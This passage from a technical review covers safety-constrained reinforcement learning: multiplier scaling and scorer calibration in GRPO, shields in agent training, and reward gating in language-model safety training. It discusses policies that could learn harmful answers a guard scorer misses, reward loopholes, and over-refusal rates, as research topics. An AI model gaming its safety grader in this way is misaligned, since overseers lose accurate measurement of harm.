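In Han's three training runs with the division in place, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7. The policies gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts on average, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO with no limit.

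Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a larger λ then increases the divisor that all prompts share. This shrinks the advantages on harmless prompts instead of strengthening those on harmful ones.

### When the reward and the cost are separate scores

The cancellation is exact only because, on harmful prompts, Han's reward and penalty both depend on p alone. If the reward measures helpfulness and a separate cost measures harm, λ still affects the update, but its real weight can differ a lot from its nominal value. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that standardising the combined score r − λc is the same as using

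$$A_i=\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_S}\,z_{r,i}-\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_c}{\sigma_S}\,z_{c,i}$$

where $z_r$ and $z_c$ are the reward and cost standardised within the group, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ are their standard deviations, and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the combined score. (Their own version also puts a weight on the reward and makes all the weights add up to 1.)

Suppose that within a group the reward and the cost are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. At λ = 1, the real weights are 0.97 on the reward and 0.24 on the cost. At λ = 4, both are 0.71, so raising λ has also reduced the weight on the reward. At λ = 40, the weight on the cost is nearly 1, the maximum.

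The distortion is worst when all answers in a group have the same reward. The cost then gets a weight of 1 for any λ above zero.

Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the scores separately before combining them as $z_r-\lambda z_c$. The weights are then 1 and λ in every group. They acknowledge that this changes the objective somewhat. For example, a group whose harm probabilities run from 0.01 to 0.03 now counts as much as one where they run from 0.1 to 0.9.

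They tested both versions on three tasks. In the first, an agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid to a goal, with 1% limits on stepping in lava and on running its battery low. When the algorithm standardised the combined score, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the agent used the violations it was allowed, and training varied less between runs. So the fault made these limits too strict, whereas in Han's runs it made the limit ineffective. The limits probably became too strict because in many groups every attempt earned the same reward for reaching the goal, which left only lava and battery to learn from.

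In the second task, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned routes through recorded traffic scenes. The target was 99% compliance with each of three rules. Before this training, the model stayed within the drivable area in 78.9% of scenes. Standardising the combined score raised this to 88.7%, and standardising its components separately raised it to 92.8%, still below the target. In the combined version, the multiplier for this rule was near its maximum and the weight on the main reward was near zero, yet progress along the route, which is part of the main reward, kept increasing.

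The driving experiment also tested a harder constraint, a reward that dropped to zero whenever the car broke any rule. Training with this reward lowered the model's overall driving score from 0.65 to 0.61, while the version with multipliers and separate standardisation reached 0.77. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to the lost learning signal, because a plan that breaks one rule scores no better than a plan that breaks all of them.

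In the third task, models solved school mathematics problems and had to keep their answers short while meeting constraints on correctness and format. A model with 7 billion parameters got 88.7% of answers right with separate standardisation and 73.1% with the combined version. PPO with multipliers got 89.1%, so the combined version's lower correctness came from how GRPO scales its scores, not from the multipliers. None of the three tasks measured harmful text or over-refusal.

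In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) independently found the same fault while training models on several rewards at once. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, if one answer passes neither test, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. Standardising each reward separately doubles the advantage for passing both. They also tried only removing the division by the standard deviation. In a test on calling software tools, the models then chose the right calls just as often but failed to learn the required output format. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots in a learned simulator, has since adopted separate standardisation for its safety cost.

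### When the scorer's average is wrong

Han's second fault is in the estimate that λ responds to. After each training step, the rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.5\,(\hat g-\varepsilon), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 10$$

where $\hat g$ is a moving average of the scorer's harm probabilities and ε is the limit. For comparing answers within a group, the scorer only has to rank them well. For this rule, its average has to match the actual rate of harm. Developers mostly judge scorers by how well they rank, and a scorer can do that very well while its average is far off.

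If the scorer's average is too high by b, λ stops changing when the measured rate equals ε, so the true rate is then ε − b. Han shows that training can settle in only three states. The examples assume a limit of 10%.

| State | Multiplier | True rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Between zero and the cap | Equal to ε − b | With b = +0.04, the policy ends at 6% |
| Switched off | Zero | At or below ε − b | With b = −0.15, the limit is really 25%, and a policy at 20% already meets it |
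| Stuck at the cap | Maximum | At or above ε − b | With b = +0.16, the limit is really −6%, which no policy can meet |

Han confirmed all three by distorting one scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising every probability to the power 0.3 turns 0.1 into 0.50, and the harm and over-refusal multipliers then both climbed to the cap in all three runs. Raising it to the power 3 turns 0.1 into 0.001. The harm multiplier then fell back to zero, and 12.2% of answers to test prompts were harmful, no better than without a limit. The harmful share was 7.5% with the undistorted scores and 7.1% with the inflated ones, but the 7.1% depended on Han's choice of cap, not on the 10% limit.

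For the cost model that Chittepu and colleagues trained on rankings alone, b could be any number.

### Repairing both faults in one model

Han's main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters that reads images and text. It set two limits of 10%, one on harmful answers to harmful prompts and one on refusals of harmless prompts. A frozen language model with 4 billion parameters scored each answer by giving probabilities for yes-or-no questions about it.

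This scorer ranked answers well but overestimated refusals. On harmless prompts, it estimated an average refusal probability of 18% when the true rate was 2%. The estimated rate therefore never met the refusal limit, and the multiplier on refusals kept rising, to between 1.5 and 3.0 by the end of training. This pushed the policy to refuse less, while the harm limit pushed it to refuse more.

Han corrected the level by fitting a map from raw probabilities to actual rates, using answers that another model had labelled. The map never reverses the order of two scores, but it gives many slightly different answers the same score, which removes distinctions the policy could learn from. Han therefore applied it to the penalty and to the average that sets λ, and kept the raw scores for the basic reward.

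The test set had 1,037 adversarial prompts from four public collections. The harmful request was in the text, in the image, or only in the combination of the two. The language model Qwen3.8-Max, which played no part in the reward, judged the answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over three runs. Before training, that share was 17.1%.

| How the algorithm scales advantages | No limits | Limits, raw scorer | Limits, calibrated scorer |
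|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the combined score (standard GRPO) | 8.9% | not tested | 10.2% |
| Doesn't divide | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Standardises each score separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Repairing only one fault had little effect. Correcting the scorer alone left the harm rate no lower than with no limit, and fixing the scaling alone reduced it by just over a percentage point. Making both repairs cut the rate by nearly half, and it was lower than under standard GRPO in all three runs. These rates were measured without an output filter, so the improvement is in the policy itself.

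The repairs slightly increased over-refusal. On 100 harmless but risky-looking questions from the MOSSBench collection, refusals rose from 1.3% under standard GRPO to 4.0%. On 300 safe questions from MSSBench, they stayed below 1%. Han's summary figure of at most 2% pools the two sets, and the easier MSSBench questions make up three quarters of the total. The harmless training prompts also came from MOSSBench, so refusals could be more common on other kinds of sensitive questions.

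Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the MOSSBench questions. Training against the two limits reduced harm about as much, with far fewer refusals.

Meeting a limit on the training prompts doesn't guarantee meeting it elsewhere. Han did not train on HADES, a benchmark that hides the request in specially optimised images. The repaired method cut harm there from 28.9% to 12.8%, which is still above 10%. The rates also depend on the judge. In one run without the division, the usual judge, which reads only text, measured a fall from 12.7% to 7.1% after calibration. A judge that could also see the images measured a fall from 20.8% to 12.6%. A human annotator who checked 200 answers agreed more often with the text-only judge, although that judge missed about a quarter of the answers the annotator called harmful.

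Han's results may also help explain why Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier did better than every fixed weight that Dai and colleagues tried. In one run with a different scorer, the harm multiplier rose to 2.0 and then settled at 1.42, and 7.6% of answers were harmful. Training with a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, hardly better than no limit, while a fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%. The higher multiplier early in the adaptive run moved the policy further, and the runs lasted only 80 steps, which was probably too short for a fixed weight of 1.42 to catch up.

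### What calibration requires

About 200 labelled answers for each of the scorer's questions were enough to reduce the error in its average to about 0.01. These answers have to come from the whole training run, because the error can change as the policy changes. The scorer's error on refusals was steady, but the scorer underestimated harm by 0.24 early in training. A developer therefore has to train once without limits, label a sample of the answers, fit the map and train again.

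The same model labelled these answers and judged the final test, so the policy might have learned that judge's particular standards. Han checked this by fitting the map to labels from a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. Without the division, harm was 6.6%, close to the 6.1% with the original labels.

The experiment used only 120 harmful and 200 harmless training prompts, and it adjusted only a small set of added parameters. It ran for 80 steps, which gives a policy little time to find answers that the scorer wrongly rates as safe and gives the map little time to go out of date. Longer training could make both problems worse.

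Han also tried a model with 8 billion parameters, but it already met the harm limit, so the calibrated multiplier stayed at zero and had no effect. The uncalibrated version raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%. No one has tested the two repairs on a large model that starts well above its limit.

### Multipliers that overshoot

Even when the scorer is accurate and the policy responds, λ can overshoot. λ keeps rising until harm is within the limit, and because the policy takes time to change, λ is too high by then. The policy then becomes overcautious until λ comes down again, and harm may return. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle in control tasks. A chatbot would probably over-refuse during the overcautious phase, and the finished model's behavior would depend partly on when training stopped.

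*Deep Reinforcement Learning* likens the usual way of updating the multiplier to integral control, in which a controller reacts to the total of all past errors. A common remedy is a PID controller, which adds terms for the current error and how fast it is changing, but the developer must then choose three settings instead of one. In a control task with several constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings kept costs reasonably steady near their limits.

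The cycle can persist even without noise or delay. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple problem in which x moves to increase the product xy and y moves to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both move at once with a step size of α, each step multiplies their squared distance from the solution by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, they circle the solution and double their distance from it in about 140 steps.

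For problems of this kind, theory generally guarantees only that the average of the parameters over all training steps approaches the solution, but users get the model from the final step. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out that a developer can't average the parameters of a large model in this way, and uses this as an argument for its fixed penalty.

Li and colleagues propose optimistic updates, which use a prediction of the next change. In their language-model experiment, the update to λ replaces the current excess over the limit, $g_t$, with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. If the average cost was 3 points over the limit at the last step and is 2 points over now, the rule uses 1 instead of 2, so λ rises more slowly. If the excess falls from 1 to 0.4, the rule uses −0.2, and λ starts to fall while the policy is still over the limit.

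They prove that with these updates the final policy and multiplier, and not only their averages, approach the solution, with an error that shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The proof has three main assumptions:

- Some policy stays strictly within every limit.
- All scores are bounded.
- The reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability.

That result is for a policy that can be any probability distribution. For a neural network, the proof also assumes that the log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and that the error in each update is small. It then guarantees only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent. The size of that neighbourhood depends partly on the minimum probability in the third assumption, which is tiny for any long answer, so the guarantee may be weak for a real language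 model.

The proof also does not account for errors in the cost model's scores. If the average score is off by b, optimistic updates still converge, but to the wrong rate of harm.

Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the published reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the harm limit with competitive rewards, while the standard version ended with worse safety scores. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard version unstable. The step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.04 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF. The experiment shows that optimistic updates work with large step sizes, but not that they improve on a carefully tuned multiplier. The reward and cost models used in training also scored the results.

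*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for a method closer to the standard one, which brings the multiplier nearly to its best value before each policy update. The proof requires an objective that curves downwards as the multiplier changes, so it doesn't apply to the ordinary Lagrangian, which is a straight line in λ. The objective still levelled off when Liu, Wu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter language model on safety data.

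## Experiments that remove the shield from trained agents

A policy trained behind a filter may do well because it has learned to be safe, or only because the filter corrects it. Researchers have to remove the filter to find out which. They have mostly done so with games, drones and racing cars, where the filter is often a shield built from exact rules. Few of these studies also test a self-adjusting multiplier, so the comparison with soft constraints is mostly indirect.

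### Two-player Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the clearest tests, which uses a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The learning agent steers one snake through a maze of corridors, and a previously trained agent steers the other. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting the other snake off so that it crashes. If their heads collide, the game is a tie.

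The snake can only change direction at crossings. While it travels down a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each exit from the next crossing:

1. It lists the positions both snakes could reach, up to 15 steps past the crossing. A model of the other snake's behaviour gives the probability of each of its turns.
2. For each exit, it calculates the probability that the learner's snake will hit the other snake or its own body within those steps. This assumes that the learner plays as safely as possible after taking that exit.
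3. It blocks every exit whose risk is above a threshold. If all of them are above it, the shield leaves only the safest one open.

For example, if three exits have risks of 0%, 30% and 60%, a threshold of 1% leaves one open and a threshold of 50% leaves two. The calculation takes less than a second for up to 17 steps, but the time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Könighofer and colleagues trained agents for 270,000 steps under four conditions. One had no shield, so the agent learned about crashes by losing games. Another had a strict shield with a 1% threshold, which blocked risky exits without penalizing the agent. The other two had informed shields, with thresholds of 1% and 50%, which also penalized the agent 100 points for every blocked exit.

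The reward in the main test encouraged reckless play. Agents earned 10 points per apple and 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. An agent could therefore gain points by cutting the other snake off, which meant getting dangerously close to it. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Mean reward without shield | Mean reward with shield |
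|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78 | 96 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 39 | 93 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 | 60 | 98 |
| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 925 | 45 | 97 |

With the shield on, the agents lost only when the other snake finished its apples first, never through a collision. The small differences in the shield-on column could easily be chance. When the shield was removed, the agent that had trained without one won only 43 fewer games, while the others won between 143 and 208 fewer. These gaps are too large to be luck in the games, but the paper gives one result per condition, so luck in training could explain part of them.

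The result for the shield without a penalty is unsurprising, because the agent never crashes. It therefore never gets a bad score for a dangerous move and can rate that move as highly as a safe one. All three shielded agents also came to rely on cutting the other snake off, a strategy that is much less risky with a shield in place.

The result for the informed shields is more surprising, because in theory a penalty for blocked actions should change the policy much as a harm cost does. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. The informed agent receives it for a turn that might lead to a crash several steps later, whereas an unshielded agent is penalized for the move that causes the crash. The link between the penalty and the danger may therefore be harder for the informed agent to learn.

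They also trained a more conservative agent, which earned 30 points per apple and no bonus for cutting off the other snake. It kept its distance and concentrated on apples. In tests without a shield, the version trained without one again earned the most reward, and the versions trained with the plain shield or the permissive informed shield hadn't learned to avoid collisions. Only training with the strict informed shield led to significantly fewer collisions. This shield penalised even slightly risky exits, and an agent with no reason to approach the other snake probably lost little by avoiding them all.

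### Dependence in other settings

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for the same problem on a larger scale. They trained 880 agents with several kinds of filter, two learning algorithms and ten random seeds per combination, and tested them with the filter on and off. They concluded that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence". They also tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that many had made the task easier for the safe method. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

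*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* traces the dependence to what the network learns. Its agents played games in which many actions, such as going downstairs, are valid only in certain places. Agents trained with an exact mask over the invalid actions did very badly when it was removed. The mask had removed any reason for the network to distinguish situations where an action is valid from those where it isn't, and the network's internal features for the two kinds of situation stayed highly correlated, at about 0.8.

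Training the network to predict which actions were valid lowered this correlation to about 0.4. The agents still needed a mask, but they scored 43.2 when they used their own predictions as the mask, compared with 43.9 with the exact mask.

### Sudden and gradual removal

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) got much better results by letting agents keep learning after removing the shield. They used six small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, the agent has to find the exit of a maze full of traps without knowing exactly where it is.

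The shield has information about which moves are possible but not about how likely each outcome is. It keeps track of every state the agent might be in. It allows an action only if, whatever happens next, the agent can still avoid all forbidden states and reach the goal.

The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. Some kept the shield throughout, and some never had one. Others had it for the first 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either all at once or gradually, as the probability that it was active fell from 1 to 0. The table shows how many of the 5,000 episodes included a violation, averaged over the six worlds.

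| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Agents whose shield was removed suddenly still committed half as many violations as agents that had never had one. When the shield was removed gradually, the violation rate after learning was only 0.1%, and the agents earned about as much reward as those that kept the shield.

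An agent that suddenly loses its shield may still try many of the actions the shield used to block, and it has to learn about all of them at once. If the shield is instead active 90% of the time, a forbidden action gets through only one time in ten. When it does, the agent experiences the bad outcome and becomes less likely to try that action again, while most of its episodes still go well. By the time the shield is removed completely, there are few forbidden actions the agent still tends to try.

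These results don't contradict the Snake study, which gave agents no chance to adapt after the shield was removed. The unshielded agents used for comparison were also much weaker here, because rewards were so rare that many of them hardly learned the task. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it survived and reached the exit after about 47. Carr and colleagues therefore see a shield partly as a way to give an agent a good start.

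### Penalising a drone for corrections

Filters for robots usually change an unsafe action as little as possible instead of blocking it, so the size of the correction can serve as the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the square of the correction to train a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The filter looked 0.4 seconds ahead and adjusted any motor command that would make a violation unavoidable.

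For comparison, they also trained drones without the filter, some with a fixed penalty for each violation, which is a simple soft constraint. The table shows how well the trained drones followed the path, on a scale up to 250. The two kinds of penalty have different units, so weights can't be compared between them.

| Training | Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
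| No filter | 0 | 200 | 222 |
| No filter | 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| No filter | 1 | 199 | 207 |
| Filter | 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter | 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter | 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter | 100 | 202 | 202 |

The drone that scored highest with the filter on, at 214, could barely fly without it. Its penalty was apparently so small that it learned to rely on the filter instead of flying safely. A drone trained with ten times that penalty weight did equally well on average with and without the filter, though its scores varied much more without it. Testing only with the filter on would have shown almost no difference between the two drones.

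The scores measure how closely the drone followed the path, not how safely it flew. Without the filter, all the drones violated the limits, though those trained with larger penalties did so less often, and with the filter on, none did. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, even after training with penalties.

In this experiment, training with the filter helped only a little if the filter stayed on after training. The best drone trained with a plain violation penalty scored 210 once it had the filter, 2% less than the best drone trained with it. During training, however, drones without the filter violated a limit in 67% to 83% of steps, compared with 0.22% for drones with it.

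*CBF-RL* (2025) is a counterexample to the advice to keep the filter. It trained a humanoid robot with a filter and an additional reward for safe actions. The robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter. The additional reward may have been essential, since the filter alone gives the policy no incentive to choose safe actions.

### Learning from the filter's corrections

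*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) compares several ways of using a filter in training, as well as a penalty with a self-adjusting multiplier. The task was to race a simulated car around a track without leaving it. All the policies drove without a filter in the final test.

Each policy learned by imitating an expert controller that was fast but left the track or turned the wrong way in 26% of its runs. Adding a filter to the expert removed all of these violations and made its laps about 1% slower. Cao and Borrelli wanted a policy that was just as safe without a filter.

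Their method alternates between an ordinary training step, which makes the policy's actions more like the expert's, and up to eight safety steps. In each safety step, the filter finds the safe action closest to the one the policy currently proposes, and training moves the policy towards it.

| Training | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitate the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
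| Add a fixed penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Add a penalty with adaptive multiplier, better of two settings | 12.8% | 5.178 s |
| Alternate with safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Copying the filtered expert more than halved the violations, but the policy still made mistakes that the expert's filter would have caught. The safety steps did much better, but the corrections themselves don't explain the gain, since the filter changed only 6% to 7.5% of the actions it checked. Cao and Borrelli attribute the gain to better training data. They collected new examples as the policy drove, and the safety steps, which were largest early in training, changed where it drove while they were building the dataset. The expert's demonstrations in those places were safer to imitate.

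To check this, Cao and Borrelli trained new policies by plain imitation on the finished datasets. Policies trained on data from a run with safety steps committed violations in 3.6% of runs, compared with 31% for policies trained on data from a run without them.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a filter used in training and an adaptive multiplier, and the filter clearly did better. But the study tried only two settings of the multiplier, and the methods used different optimisers for the safety part. The penalties and the multiplier relied on the filter's corrections too, so all these methods needed a filter accurate enough to learn from. Cao and Borrelli still consider a runtime filter a sensible backup, because their guarantees apply only to states in the training data.

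### The case for keeping the shield

For a robot that learns in the real world, safety during training may be reason enough to use a shield. An unshielded agent learns to avoid accidents only by having them. In one grid world that Pranger and Könighofer tested, unshielded agents learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept slipping into lava throughout training. In another, unshielded agents never learned to evade a hostile agent, while shielded agents learned to quickly.

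Shielded agents also often need less experience, because fewer of their episodes end early. The drones needed 2.5 times as many steps to reach a score of 200 with standard training as they did with a filter. Each step with the filter took about five times as long in that simulation, however, so filtered training needed about twice as much computing time.

An overcautious shield can make an agent perform worse. The strictest Snake shield sometimes kept the agent away from apples, which gave the other snake time to win. In one of the grid worlds used by Carr and colleagues, a rover has to cross the map without running out of fuel. When episodes were very short, unshielded agents did better because they risked running out, while shielded agents turned back to refuel and ran out of time.

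An agent's dependence on its filter does little harm if the filter stays on after training. Oh and colleagues proved that a policy combined with a perfect filter can perform as well as any safe policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deploys each robot policy with the filter it trained with, and the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger corrections.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the shield from agents that decide both what to do and how long to wait before acting again. It concludes that a reward for stability could not replace the shield, which let the agents act less often and still stay in control.

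Training through the filter matters more in some tasks than in others. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated car to circle an area without leaving it. When the policy trained through the filter, its return was 19.2 and 100% of runs were safe. When the filter was added after training, the return was 9.0 and 98.4% of runs were safe. For their walking humanoid, training through the filter made little difference. A simpler filter added to a finished policy kept the robot safe 99.71% of the time, compared with 99.95% for a policy trained through their learned filter, and the returns were nearly equal.

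### What carries over to language models

The finding most likely to carry over to language models is that results with the filter on are a poor measure of the policy itself. The Snake agents' win counts differed by at most 19 with the shield and by up to 172 without it. This does not depend on the game, so a developer who trains a language model behind a filter should also measure the violation rate with the filter off.

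A shield's main benefit is preventing harm during training, which matters less for language models than for drones. A crash can destroy a drone, but a harmful answer written during training normally reaches no user. Prevention matters more when the language model is an agent that can already act on real systems.

The shields in these experiments also differ from guards for free text in having exact rules. The Snake shield uses the map and a model of its opponent, and the grid worlds used by Carr and colleagues have at most about 6,000 states. Pranger and Könighofer say that their software still works only for small state spaces. A guard for free text has no such model and misses some harmful answers, so depending on it is more dangerous than depending on a perfect shield. Even if a guard catches nine harmful answers in ten, the number that reach users still rises tenfold when the policy writes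 ten times as many.

Snake has so few possible actions that the informed shields could check every exit at each crossing and penalise all the dangerous ones, including those the agent hadn't chosen. A guard model in language training lacks this advantage, because it can only penalise answers that the policy writes. But its penalty falls on the harmful answer itself, not on an earlier move that might lead to harm. Könighofer and colleagues' explanation for why their informed shields failed therefore mostly doesn't apply, and informed filters may work better for text than they did in Snake.

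Language models also start from a different point than game agents. An untrained Snake agent hasn't learned to avoid crashes, and a shield removes the experience that would have taught it to. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about what is dangerous, and it may have had some safety training. The penalty for drifting from the reference model then keeps it close to its original behaviour. Game agents usually have no such penalty, so they can learn new unsafe behaviour while a shield is in place.

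A language model whose filter gives no signal about blocked answers would probably stay about as harmful as it was at the start. This is acceptable if the reference model is already safe, but not if it is a helpful model with no safety training.

To remove a language model's filter gradually, the developer would have to add a soft constraint, in the form of a harm cost in the reward, as the filter is phased out. In the grid worlds, an agent that takes a forbidden action without the shield loses points or its chance to reach the goal. A language model that gives a harmful answer without its filter may instead get a high score for helpfulness, and phasing out the filter would then teach the model to be harmful.

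## Experiments that put hard gates, blocks or rewrites into language-model training

A guard can influence a language model's training without blocking anything a user would see. Its verdict can reduce the reward for a harmful answer, reverse a preference in the training data, mark a point from which the model must learn to recover, or trigger a rewrite that the model then learns to imitate. All of these methods are meant to change the policy itself, and most of the studies tested the trained model without the guard.

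### Gating the reward

*Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's chat models of that year, used a switch in the reward. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each with scores from 0 to 1, and combined them as

$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag or } R_{\text{safety}}<0.15\\ R_{\text{helpful}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.8. Its reward is 0.8 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Once the safety score is above the threshold, raising it further does not increase the reward.

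On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it. On an untagged prompt, such an answer would receive its full helpfulness score, and training would reinforce it. On tagged prompts, helpfulness didn't count, so the reward didn't favor a careful answer over a refusal with the same safety score.

The formula can also wrongly rank a harmful answer above a refusal. On an untagged prompt, a refusal gets its helpfulness score, which might be 0.05, while a harmful answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14.

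Meta tested the finished model's own answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons. That result came from a long training pipeline, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the switch.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a smoother gate that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The reward for an answer is

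$$r = h\cdot s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0, and a borderline one falls in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

If the harm cost is c = 1 − s, the formula becomes r = h − hc. The harm penalty is then weighted by the answer's own helpfulness, h, whereas the Lagrangian method would use λ. This weight varies from answer to answer, never exceeds 1, and doesn't change with how often the policy causes harm.

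The table compares the product with two fixed weights on c, using invented scores for a question about how car thieves work.

| Answer | h | s | h × s | h − 0.5c | h − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Overview with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | **0.75** | 0.30 |
| Broad overview | 0.7 | 1 | **0.70** | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
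| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.5, the risky overview scores highest, and even the full instructions outscore a refusal with alternatives. The product favours the broad overview and requires no choice of weight. It also gives the flat refusal the same score as the full instructions, so without the credit for indirect help, the reward would give the model no reason to refuse rather than answer harmfully.

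The gate closes completely only at s = 0. If the risky overview had h = 1 and s = 0.8, it would score 0.8 and win.

An error in the safety score changes the reward in proportion to helpfulness. If the grader wrongly gave the broad overview s = 0.5, its reward would fall to 0.35. The overview with some risky detail would then score highest, at 0.63, and the model would learn to include that detail. If the grader missed the danger in the full instructions and gave them s = 1, they would earn the maximum reward.

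### What safe-completion training changed

OpenAI had previously trained its models to comply or refuse based mostly on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with a request for the current, wiring and battery needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The earlier reasoning model o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more malicious. GPT-5 withheld the numbers even for the neutral wording, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the manufacturer.

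Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. An automated grader rated the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful than the other model's, by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale. The helpfulness gains on other prompts were small.

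Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They also compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The safety gains from o3 to GPT-5 were larger, at 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, according to the automated grader. GPT-5's failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is a more capable model with different training data, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method.

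Even that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the product formula, because the safe-completion model also learned from different examples before reinforcement learning. Those examples showed it how to answer fully, answer in general terms, or refuse and redirect. The comparison model learned to refuse, so the results don't show how the product would compare with a weighted harm cost. The graders scored the models' own answers, and the experiment had no output filter.

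### Letting a guard supply the reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, used an off-the-shelf guard model, Qwen3Guard, for scoring. Their model can look up safety rules while it reasons. A safe answer to a harmful prompt gets a reward of 1.5. On a harmless but sensitive prompt, the model gets 0.5 for a safe answer and another 1.0 for not refusing. A hard gate sets the whole reward to zero if the model invents rules instead of looking them up.

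Adding the reward terms leaves a loophole that multiplying them would close. If the guard judges an answer to a sensitive prompt both compliant and unsafe, the answer still earns 1.0, twice as much as a safe refusal.

The 8-billion-parameter version first imitated examples from a larger model, which left it refusing 15.0% of harmless requests on average. Reinforcement learning cut this to 4.3% and raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 97.2% to 99.0%. The final refusal rate was slightly below the original model's 5.1%, but the whole reduction came from OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark from the same collection as the sensitive training prompts. On the other four benchmarks, the trained model refused more often than the original, for example 5.6% against 3.2% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

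Qwen3Guard also judged the final tests, so if the policy learned to give harmful answers that the guard misses, the evaluation would count them as safe.

### Excluding harmful answers from the target

SafeDPO, the method of Kim and colleagues, applies a hard rule to the training data instead of the reward. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. People label each answer as safe or harmful, and SafeDPO uses the labels to edit the pairs:

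| Preferred answer | Other answer | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or harmful | Keep the pair |
| Harmful | Safe | Swap them, so the safe answer wins |
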